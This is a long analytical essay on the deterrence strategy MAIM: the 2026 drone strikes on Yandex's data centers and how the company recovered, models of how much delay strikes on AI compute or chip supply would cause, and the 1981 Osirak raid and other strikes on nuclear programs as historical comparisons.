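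Russia's defense ministry said its air defenses shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir strike, over 16 regions as well as Crimea and the Black Sea. The figure comes from one side in a war and covers every target in that area, so it can't be used to calculate an interception rate for Vladimir. But it is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on defenses that let some weapons through.

### How Yandex recovered

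Yandex recovered much sooner than Amazon's Gulf regions. It restored its key cloud services on October 23, twelve days after the last strike on its sites. According to a letter to customers described in Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026), the cloud platform returned to normal terms of service on November 19, six weeks after the first strike.

Yandex's recovery relied on moving computing work elsewhere. Its engineers opened a new availability zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to Vedomosti's summary of a December 2 company broadcast, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Yandex also had spare capacity and had bought equipment in advance, so it did not plan to raise its capital spending for the year, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" отозвал прогнозы по финпоказателям на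 2026 г. после атак на дата-центры* (2026). However, the company withdrew its forecasts for annual revenue and earnings.

A company can restore a service before it repairs the site that used to run it, so the damaged buildings did not necessarily reopen in six weeks. Experts who spoke to Kommersant in October expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. A single "outage time" quoted for an attack usually covers either the service or the site, not both.

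Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and permanently lost the other 2.84%, which Meduza estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. On Yandex Disk, a file storage service that keeps copies at different sites, the company had restored access to 99.99% of data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

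An AI developer would care most about its model weights, which are tiny by comparison and easy to copy to several places. The Yandex customers who lost data had no backup on the platform, but a frontier developer is unlikely to leave its weights without one.

### The supercomputers in the damaged buildings

Yandex trains its AI models, including YandexGPT, on three supercomputers, two of which were at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. People often describe the sites in both wars as ordinary cloud facilities, but that description doesn't quite fit these two. The events of October 2026 are therefore the nearest thing so far to a kinetic strike on a site where a company trains AI.

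Accounts conflict on whether the attacks damaged the three Yandex supercomputers. T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, concluded that soot and smoke had put all three out of action, that cleaning could take up to half a year, and that sanctions would make damaged Nvidia chips very slow to replace. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) restated this as a setback of "years". Yandex later said that the drones had not damaged the supercomputers, that it had moved all three to new sites, and that they would keep training language models, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*.

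Yandex knows the condition of its machines, while outsiders could only infer it, but the company also had investors to reassure, and no independent inspection has confirmed or refuted its statement. Even by its own account, Yandex lost training time, because a supercomputer cannot train anything while engineers are moving it, and the company gave no date for switching the machines back on. If the statement is true, the fire closed an entire site but left its AI chips usable, which shows that a strike can put a building out of service while destroying little of the compute inside.

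The machines were also very small by the standards of 2026. Their combined peak speed, from the figures in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*, is about 70 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Nvidia rates at 19.5 trillion calculations per second on the same high-precision arithmetic:

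(70 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (19.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3,600 chips

For AI training, an A100 has roughly a third of the performance of an H100, so the three machines together come to about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as many. Moving a few thousand chips within weeks is a poor guide to how quickly a million could be moved, since that would need a new site with around a gigawatt of power.

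### Why Ukraine attacked

President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first strike, but on the same day he said Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion". The stated purpose was therefore retaliation, and Zelensky did not give slowing Russian AI as a reason. Ukrainian military analysts say such strikes also hamper Russian logistics and weaken the digital systems that help Russia command its forces.

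Ukraine probably meant to hit the Yandex data center in Sasovo, given two more strikes on Yandex within three days. The target was unclear at first because the data center is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defense industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* noted that either could have been the target.

Another claim, that the strikes had silenced Russian troll farms, spread quickly online. It was based on a chart showing a sharp fall in automated traffic from Yandex's network. Ilya Lozovsky, an editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, pointed out that such traffic comes from sources such as search engine requests, not fake social media accounts.

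### What carries over to an attack on an AI project

Both cases support the physical premise of the fourth rung on the MAIM ladder. Drones that cost a tiny fraction of what a data center does can shut one down, and both Iran and Ukraine treated commercial data centers as legitimate targets, whether or not the law does. Ukraine struck several hundred kilometers inside a country with extensive air defenses.

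Differences in size limit the comparison. The two Yandex sites whose capacity is public were designed for roughly 40 to 63 megawatts, while the five largest American sites each supply more than 600 megawatts to their computers. Kaluga, the larger of the two Yandex sites, lost only some of its modules. A campus ten or twenty times larger, spread over several buildings, would probably lose a smaller share of its capacity to an attack of the same size.

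The recovery at Yandex gives more support to Wildeford and Delaney's argument that a developer could shift its work after a strike. Yandex lost all or part of three data centers out of six (by Meduza's count) and had its main services running again within weeks. But a frontier training run would be harder to move than a cloud business's thousands of separate jobs, which engineers can restart one at a time wherever there is room, because it is a single job that needs a great many linked chips free at the same time.

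The politics of these attacks are further removed from the case that MAIM describes. Amazon's buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain, and the United States was already bombing Iran when the drones arrived. Ukraine did strike the homeland of a nuclear-armed power, but it has no nuclear weapons and had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than four years. Both attackers were already at war. A Chinese strike on Texas, or an American one on Inner Mongolia, would start a war between nuclear powers, a consequence that neither Iran nor Ukraine had to weigh.

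The reactions may matter more to MAIM than the damage, because MAIM depends on AI data centers remaining easy to hit. Within weeks of the first strikes on Yandex, operators and governments had begun to spread out, duplicate or bury what they could. Yandex is distributing its infrastructure more widely and now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines. On November 2, President Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data center operators to hold 10% of their capacity in reserve for services that the state wants to keep available during attacks and internet shutdowns. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground, and some Russian companies have looked into renting servers in Kazakhstan.

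## How long would rebuilding take, and how much delay would strikes buy?

Amazon's Gulf sites were still offline six months after drones first hit them. Losing a site might set an AI developer back by more or less time than the site was offline, depending on how much computing capacity the developer had left and how quickly new chips arrived.

### What a strike destroys and what survives

A strike destroys chips, buildings, and power and cooling equipment, but it does much less damage to a project's technical knowledge. Code and training methods are as easy to copy as model weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, so the attacker might have its own copy. Most AI researchers work in offices far from the data centers and would survive an attack on one.

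Most of a half-finished training run would also survive if the developer kept saved versions of the model at another site. These copies, which help developers recover from covert sabotage too, would limit the loss to the work done since the last save. The developer would still need another data center to continue the run. With a third as many chips, the rest of the run would take about three times as long.

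Even a very destructive attack could leave a large country with a lot of compute. The five largest American sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, a little under a fifth of the national total by the earlier estimate, so the total is roughly 27 million. Destroying 90% of it would leave 2.7 million, nearly twice what Colossus 2 holds and about as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. But those chips would be scattered over many smaller sites, which would make them harder to use for a single training run.

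### How long replacements take

According to Epoch, builders now finish the largest data centers in under two years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it takes about three years to go from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer in the United States, as quoted on a personal blog (stephenvantran, 2025). A developer with a suitable building can go much faster. In 2024, xAI put about 100,000 chips into a disused factory in Memphis and had them running in 122 days.

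Much of the usual wait comes from queues for permits and grid connections, not construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled data center finances and concluded that "time to power" affects returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or about an eighth of what the site costs to build at Epoch's price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Companies therefore have good reason to hurry even in peacetime, and after an attack a government could waive permits and move a developer to the front of the queue.

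A government can't easily shorten the wait for equipment. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years in 2025, and makers of large gas turbines were already selling delivery slots for the end of the decade. A state in a hurry could take equipment meant for other projects, but that would set those projects back.

Chips are the hardest part to replace in bulk. Chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). New manufacturing capacity takes years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

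Replacing 90% of American compute would cost roughly $800 billion at Epoch's prices. Even if the government found the money, factories could not deliver that many extra chips quickly, so the country would have to recover mainly with chips it already expected to receive.

### How growth makes up the loss

Those expected deliveries are large because the stock of compute is growing fast. A simple calculation, not taken from any published source, illustrates roughly how much they would help.

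Call a country's compute at the moment of the strike 1, and suppose that it would otherwise grow g-fold each year. After t years it would have been gᵗ. If the strike destroys a fraction d and new supply arrives as planned, the country has gᵗ − d instead. Without the strike it would have passed that level at an earlier date, and the gap between the two dates is its lag:

lag = t − ln(gᵗ − d) ÷ ln g

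Threefold a year is a reasonable guess for recent growth in compute, because power at the largest site has been growing about 2.3-fold a year and newer chips do more work with the same power. The table gives the lag for several cases, beginning with the loss of the five largest American sites. The last column shows how long the country would take to regain the compute it had just before the strike.

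| Share destroyed | Yearly growth | Lag at once | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time to regain old stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3× | 2 months | 3 weeks | 1 week | 2 months |
| 50% | 3× | 8 months | 2 months | 3 weeks | 4 months |
| 90% | 3× | 2.1 years | 4 months | 5 weeks | 7 months |
| 90% | 2× | 3.3 years | 10 months | 4 months | 11 months |

As the third row shows, losing 90% of its compute puts the country back where it was 2.1 years ago. New deliveries restore the old stock in seven months, because factories now produce far more chips than they did then. The initial 2.1-year lag is close to an estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years.

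The delay depends as much on how fast compute grows as on the size of the strike. If compute only doubles each year, perhaps because chip factories can't keep up with demand, then a year after the same 90% loss the country is ten months behind instead of four.

The calculation leaves out several things that would lengthen the delay. Researchers can't run some experiments while the chips are missing, and later deliveries don't make up for the lost time. One way to count this loss is to compare a country's total computation to date, instead of the chips it has on a given day. By that measure, the 90% strike with threefold growth produces a lag that peaks at a little over four months about a year after the attack, and the lag is still almost three months at the two-year mark. A strike might also wreck the halls that were waiting for new chips, and investors might refuse to pay for more, as the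 Emirates' revised plans suggest.

Including other omitted factors would shorten the estimated delay. One is better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year and the strike didn't slow that improvement, every lag in the rows that assume threefold annual growth would halve.

### A model of strikes on compute

By May 2026, Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and national security, had published a more detailed model that includes many of these effects. Delaney mentored the project, and Abecassis and Adam Khoja, who take opposite sides on MAIM, gave feedback.

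The model's target is the effective compute needed to train either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms running on it, so if a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips count double. Choussat bases the targets on milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also uses the group's model of how compute speeds up software progress. For growth in the world's compute, he uses a forecast by Romeo Dean, who has worked with the group.

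Choussat uses Epoch's data to divide compute among countries and sites, but takes China's share from separate estimates. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute. He lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike because he expects the United States to restrict China's legal chip imports, chip smuggling and renting of chips abroad. He then removes part of a country's compute and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

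His "minimal" strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50% to 90% of existing compute barely changes when a country reaches superintelligence because, as in the table, most of the compute it will eventually use has yet to arrive. Attacks on chip factories can cause a delay almost ten times as long.

"Medium" strikes hit both data centers and chip supply. The longest delay they cause is not much greater than from hitting chip supply alone, but they stay effective for longer. In the "maximal" case, the attacker first destroys 90% of the country's compute, then each month destroys 90% of whatever compute the country adds. This works much better, partly because extra compute has diminishing returns for research, so the last few chips matter most. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, for example, losing half the chips would still leave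 71% of the speed, losing 90% would leave 32%, and losing 99% would leave 10%.

Even then, Choussat found no scenario in which an attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. His summary gives a looser range of one to five years for strikes in general. The two figures are compatible if the longest delays come from earlier attacks, when chip supply matters most. The low end of the range is harder to reconcile with his results, because a single round of strikes on data centers alone caused so little delay. In the simple calculation, too, a country regains its old stock within a year in every case. A strike on the five largest sites would set it back about two months, well short of the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances.

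Choussat summarizes the result as "delay, not denial." Abecassis reached a similar view from tabletop exercises, and writes in his essay for MIRI that he had not yet seen even kinetic strikes halt AI development in any of them. But the model and the exercises share some assumptions about how AI progresses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

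### Why chip factories matter more at first

If a country's compute triples every year, 89% of what it will have in two years does not exist yet. Destroying every data center today would not affect that 89%, while shutting the factories would prevent most of it.

The table extends the simple calculation to show the contrast, assuming threefold growth, a 90% loss in each case, and factories that stay shut throughout.

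| What the attacker destroys | Lag at once | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | 25 months | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| New chip supply | none | 10 months | 18 months |
| Both | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| Both, and 90% of what the country still manages to add | 25 months | 35 months | 43 months |

A strike on data centers causes a large initial lag that shrinks over time, while the lag from lost chip supply grows from zero. When an attack does both, the lag stays steady, which fits Choussat's finding that adding chip supply to the attack makes the delay last longer. If software efficiency also tripled each year regardless of the strike, the lags two years after the strike in the bottom two rows would fall to about one year and two years, not far from Choussat's figures.

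The advantage of hitting factories fades as superintelligence gets closer. If a developer is three months from finishing, then at the same growth rate, only 24% of the compute it will have at the finish remains to be made, and it may not need that 24%. An attacker who has waited that long must strike the data centers themselves. But the evidence that could justify an attack also gets stronger late in development, which makes it harder to choose when to strike.

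The period in which strikes on factories would work best may be shorter than it once seemed, because forecasts of AI progress have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

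Advanced AI relies on chips from a few factories, so a war fought for other reasons could also delay it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably delay advanced AI by years, because TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips at the time. TSMC's employees or the United States might sabotage the factories, or China might keep them running and take the chips for itself. TSMC's production in Arizona has since reduced the dependence on Taiwan but not ended it.

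China might also disrupt chip supply deliberately. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that Beijing could try to slow American AI if its leaders thought a breakthrough was near. It notes that China has already begun to pressure sensitive American supply chains. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt China too. Choussat points out that China relies heavily on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled, which are made by Taiwan's TSMC. If the United States then struck back at Chinese compute, China could end up further behind than it started.

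### Handing the surviving chips to one developer

A country under attack could also change who uses its compute. Much of it normally serves customers or belongs to companies that are not leading the race. Choussat models a government that seizes 90% of both the surviving compute and later additions, and gives it all to the leading developer for research. In the medium scenario, this reallocation almost cancels the delay.

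A rough example shows how that is possible. Suppose that the leading developer has a quarter of the country's compute and, as Choussat assumes at the outset, spends 37% of that on serving customers. Its research then uses about 16% of the national total:

0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.16

If a strike destroys half the country's compute and the government gives the developer 90% of what remains, the developer has 45% of the old total, almost three times what its researchers had before. Even after a 90% loss, the same share would give it 9%, a little over half of what its researchers had before. The strike would have to destroy more than about 82% of the country's compute to leave the researchers with less than they had before.

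An attack on chip supply alone could backfire, because the target country's government could still seize all the existing chips. Choussat calls weak strikes "involuntary industrial policy" and gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into pooling the country's compute. The leading American developer might then have more compute than if China had done nothing.

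*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China has had enough chips to match the largest American training runs despite having far less compute overall. This supports the general point that a country can make up for a small stock of chips by concentrating them on one training run. The paper also projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make this approach harder for a country with a depleted stock.

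Seizure would probably be slower and less efficient than in the model, where the government hands over the chips in the same month as the strike. The surviving chips would be spread across many sites and would include Google's and Amazon's own designs as well as Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt software to each type of chip and link distant sites, and training across those sites would be less efficient. Banks, hospitals and government agencies would lose computing they depend on. A determined government could overcome much of this, but it would take more than a month, and the leading developer would have less computing power in the meantime.

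### How firm is the three-year limit?

Choussat calculates the effect of destroying a given share of a country's compute, regardless of how many targets that takes. He conservatively estimates that a serious attack would have to hit several dozen targets across data centers and the chip supply chain, and a Chinese attack on the United States would have to hit significantly more than an American attack on China. An attack on that many targets would hardly resemble the limited strike described in the fourth rung of the MAIM ladder.

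Several dozen may be too few for a 90% loss. Epoch's 99 sites hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, while the United States has about 70%. Even if all 99 were American, they would hold at most two-thirds of American compute:

0.46 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.66

An attacker would have to destroy all of them and then find many smaller sites that Epoch has not identified. Compute may become more concentrated as the largest campuses grow, which would make this easier, but fear of attack would push developers to spread their compute out. The 90% cases are therefore best read as an upper limit on what conventional strikes could achieve.

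In the maximal scenario, the attacker has to keep finding and destroying new sites for years. Repeated strikes would give the defender time to disperse its chips and improve its defenses, making each new round harder than the last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question.

Other assumptions may lead the model to underestimate the delays. It assumes that the defender stays in the race and spends whatever it takes to keep building on the original schedule. Choussat expects private investors and insurers to pull back after an attack, and a government might take months to replace them or decide it can't afford to. A frightened public might also want the project stopped. Iraq put far more effort into its nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but other governments might react differently.

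The treatment of software progress is the least certain part of the model, and errors there could make the estimated delay too long or too short. If researchers are close to methods that need far less compute, the surviving chips may be enough and a strike might gain almost no time. But in an intelligence recursion, AI systems do the research, so destroying the chips they run on would remove most of the research capacity as well as the equipment for experiments. The delay could then be longer than experience with human researchers suggests. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so there is no direct evidence on which effect would be larger.

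The delay might also be worth less than its length suggests. States might want the time to avoid being overpowered, or to make AI safer before anyone builds a superintelligence. Choussat argues that a strike would damage both aims. The defender would see the attacker as an urgent threat and have less reason to treat it generously if the defender still won the race. The defender would probably move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and concentrate on weapons that could prevent another attack. Two years of delay would be valuable if they were spent calmly on safety research, but if the defender spent them on emergency military development, the attacker could face a more dangerous project than the one it bombed.

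## What did the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor achieve?

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from making a nuclear bomb. The raid is the best-known preventive attack on another country's technology program, and people still disagree about whether it slowed Iraq's work toward a bomb or drove Iraq to try harder. A state considering bombing a rival's data centers would face the same uncertainty.

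Much of the disagreement is about how a country gets the explosive material for a bomb, which can be either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists can then separate it out. Enrichment uses centrifuges or other machines to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and doesn't require a reactor. Osirak offered Iraq a possible route to plutonium, but after the raid Iraq turned mainly to enrichment.

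### How Israel came to bomb the reactor

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. It nevertheless asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium for weapons. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, still publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

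Israel first used diplomacy to try to get France to cancel the sale. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, reports that when this failed, Israel leaked stories to the press that portrayed Osirak as a weapons project. Sabotage followed in April 1979, when intruders blew up reactor parts at La Seyne-sur-Mer in southern France, three days before the core was due to leave for Iraq. Reiter attributes the explosions to Israeli intelligence. Time's *Attack - and Fallout* reports that the damage delayed delivery by two years, but Ramberg considers the operation a failure because it did not destroy the core.

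In 1980, an unidentified killer in Paris murdered an Egyptian engineer who was working for the Iraqi program. Two Iraqi engineers were also murdered, and Reiter thinks Israeli agents may have been responsible for all three deaths. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, but the companies kept exporting.

Iran carried out the first open attack on September 30, 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded it. Iranian jets bombed the nuclear complex but did no lasting damage to the reactor. The raid also made the reactor harder to monitor, because Iraq then claimed the building was unsafe and kept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) out for a few months.

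These steps followed much the same order as the MAIM ladder, from spying through covert sabotage to an air strike, but without cyberattacks. Neither Iraq nor France backed down before the strike, although Israel had warned that failed diplomacy could lead to "other actions".

Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could release radiation. At a cabinet meeting on October 14, 1980, the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb. Ministers also warned of political consequences. But Begin prevailed. He saw the reactor as a threat of another Holocaust.

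### The raid and the reaction

Eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs in less than two minutes, and eight of the bombs hit, according to The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. All the Israeli pilots returned safely.

The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) reports that the bombs destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room, both above ground. Many components below ground had little or no damage. Iraq later planned to reuse some of Osirak's pumps, heat exchangers and generators in a secret reactor, which it never built.

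Israel justified the raid as self-defense, saying Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon, but all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter in *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not comply.

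The resolution also called the raid a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, since Iraq had opened its declared facilities to the IAEA and the agency had found nothing wrong. A government that expects an attack anyway has less reason to let inspectors in. This could also be a problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want its more stable versions to include verification.

The raid's reputation improved after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. The Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025) notes that Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, opened a June 2025 New York Times article defending Israel's war on Iran with his memory of the raid.

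### Could Osirak have produced a bomb?

Defenders of the raid think Osirak could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. In 1990, Israeli specialists told reporters that without the strike, Iraq would already have made enough there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the strike had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

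Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column below divides five kilograms by each estimate. The most advanced bomb designs need roughly that much, though Iraq would probably have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, using spare places in the core | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
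| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, using a uranium blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The CIA's two figures for a rebuilt Osirak differ widely because they assume different methods. A blanket, which is a layer of uranium around the core that catches escaping neutrons, could make ten times as much plutonium as the spare places in the core. It was therefore the faster route to a bomb, but the CIA strongly believed that Iraq would struggle to build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing.

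French technicians were due to work at the reactor until 1989. To secretly produce enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Production would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France could have cut off the supply. Some critics of the inspections argued that Iraq could have blacked out the cameras or kept inspectors away, as it did in 1980. Iraq could have evaded the IAEA this way, but it would still have had to hide the work from the French technicians and obtain enough fuel.

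The critics of the raid have the better case on the reactor itself, but that doesn't mean Osirak was harmless. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq meant to use the reactor to gain the know-how for a later one hidden from inspectors. France had also delivered about 12 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium as fuel, which survived the raid. In 1983 the CIA thought the strike had removed Iraq's option of diverting this fuel, but Iraq tried to divert it after invading Kuwait and ran out of time.

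### What Iraq did next

Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear effort was in poor shape. Saddam had imprisoned two of his leading scientists, and the war with Iran was draining the budget. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after the American invasion of 2003, describes the pursuit of a weapon in this period as "directionless and disorganized".

Saddam then released one of the scientists, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, and put him back to work in September 1981. He told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and would build one in secret. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the new program went ahead elsewhere. The deception seems to have worked. Nearly two years after the raid, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq.

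According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The numbers come from Jafar's memoir and an interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written with him came to think he exaggerated. The growth was probably large, but the exact figures, though often repeated, are less certain.

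The growth also does not show how much closer Iraq came to a bomb. Enrichment was harder than taking plutonium from a reactor, so part of the extra money went toward difficulties that the raid had caused. Tamsett's defense of the strike centers on this added difficulty. As Reiter summarizes it, Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq into a technology it could not master in time, and that the lack of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 proves the strike worked.

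Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case. Its scientists had not yet solved several design problems common to plutonium and uranium bombs, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core. They had, however, made progress on enrichment. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and by then Iraq would have enough material for one bomb.

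Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path. This mixed conclusion fits the evidence better than a claim of simple success or failure. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived. Reiter accepts that strict inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to a secret program anyway, but argues that the raid probably made it start sooner.

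The nuclear program ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. American and allied bombing in 1991 missed significant parts of the enrichment program because the planners did not know about them. International inspectors found and dismantled the rest after the war.

Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program just long enough that Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a bomb. Even if Pollack is right about the delay, no Israeli planner in 1981 could have counted on that invasion. If Saddam had waited a few more years, people might now remember the raid as having led to an Iraqi bomb.

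### How far the comparison with data centers goes

Osirak was a single building, which Ramberg calls a "solitary, soft target". Eight aircraft destroyed it in one raid, removing Iraq's only near-term source of plutonium. No data center is as important to a large country's AI industry as Osirak was to Iraq's plutonium route. The five largest American sites together hold less than a fifth of the country's compute, so an attacker would need many successful raids to do comparable damage to American AI.

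Iraq also couldn't replace the reactor. The CIA thought France would need one to three years to rebuild it, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay, but France decided not to do it, so the delay lasted. Chips are easier to replace because factories continually make them by the million.

China is closer to Iraq's position than the United States is, because it relies heavily on foreign-designed chips that its main rival can restrict. But the United States can restrict those exports without a strike. If it did bomb a Chinese data center, export controls would probably do more than the physical damage to prolong the loss.

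The balance of power was also very different from that between the United States and China. Israel already had nuclear weapons, though it has never officially confirmed this, and Iraq had none. Iraq was at war with Iran and in no position to start another war, and none of the main Arab states responded with force. Israel therefore faced almost no consequences beyond diplomatic condemnation. A nuclear-armed great power could do far more harm to an attacker, so Israel's experience is weak evidence of whether the United States or China could avoid retaliation for a similar strike.

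Iraq hid its new program partly with advice from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, on dispersing buildings and masking their heat. An AI developer's gigawatt data center would give off too much heat to mask, although a group of smaller sites might escape notice. But the developer may not need to hide the building at all. The same chips can serve customers or train a superintelligence, so a government could move its project into ordinary commercial data centers and conceal only what the chips were being used for.

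The attacked country's skills matter too. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state just starting on nuclear technology may give up after a strike because rebuilding looks too expensive, while a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and may become more determined. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis based on only a few cases. If it also holds for AI, the United States and China belong in the second group. They have the researchers, the code and probably copies of the model weights, whereas Iraq in 1981 was still learning to run a large reactor.

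A strike on AI data centers might provoke a smaller expansion than the Osirak raid did. Saddam had been neglecting his nuclear program, so he could expand it enormously once he decided that it mattered. Leading AI developers already buy chips about as fast as factories can make them, and an attack could not make them buy 17 times as many. But an attack could persuade a government to take over a project it had left to private companies, which would change who controls the chips. The closest parallel to Saddam's expansion would be the seizure of compute in Choussat's model.

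The value of a delay also depends on how fast events move. Iraq's defeat, which was unrelated to the raid, ended its nuclear program ten years later. A strike on a few data centers might delay an AI project by only a few months. The attacker would have to plan beforehand how to use those months, because it would have far less time than Israel had for an unrelated event to end the project.

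## What do other strikes on nuclear programs add, and the ones never launched?

The strike on Osirak is one of more than a dozen attacks that states have made on other countries' nuclear facilities since 1941. States have also planned attacks that they never carried out. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered the known cases of both kinds up to 2000 and tested what made an attack more likely. They then examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether the attacks had delayed the target's program.

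### When states attack, and how often it works

States rarely attack a nuclear program unless they have already fought the country that owns it. In Fuhrmann and Kreps' main statistical model, the coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. It is almost three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This rules out a slip in the calculation, but not a problem with the choice of cases.

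The target's type of government matters too. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that strikes on the nuclear programs of states without nuclear weapons have all been against undemocratic governments. If attacks on AI projects followed the same pattern, an American attack on a Chinese project would have more precedent than the Chinese attack on an American one that Delaney considers.

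Another result seems to favor MAIM, although it comes only from data on targets without nuclear weapons. In an early version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers, who will accept serious consequences if the danger looks grave enough. We can't infer from this how a state would behave if it risked nuclear retaliation from the country it bombed.

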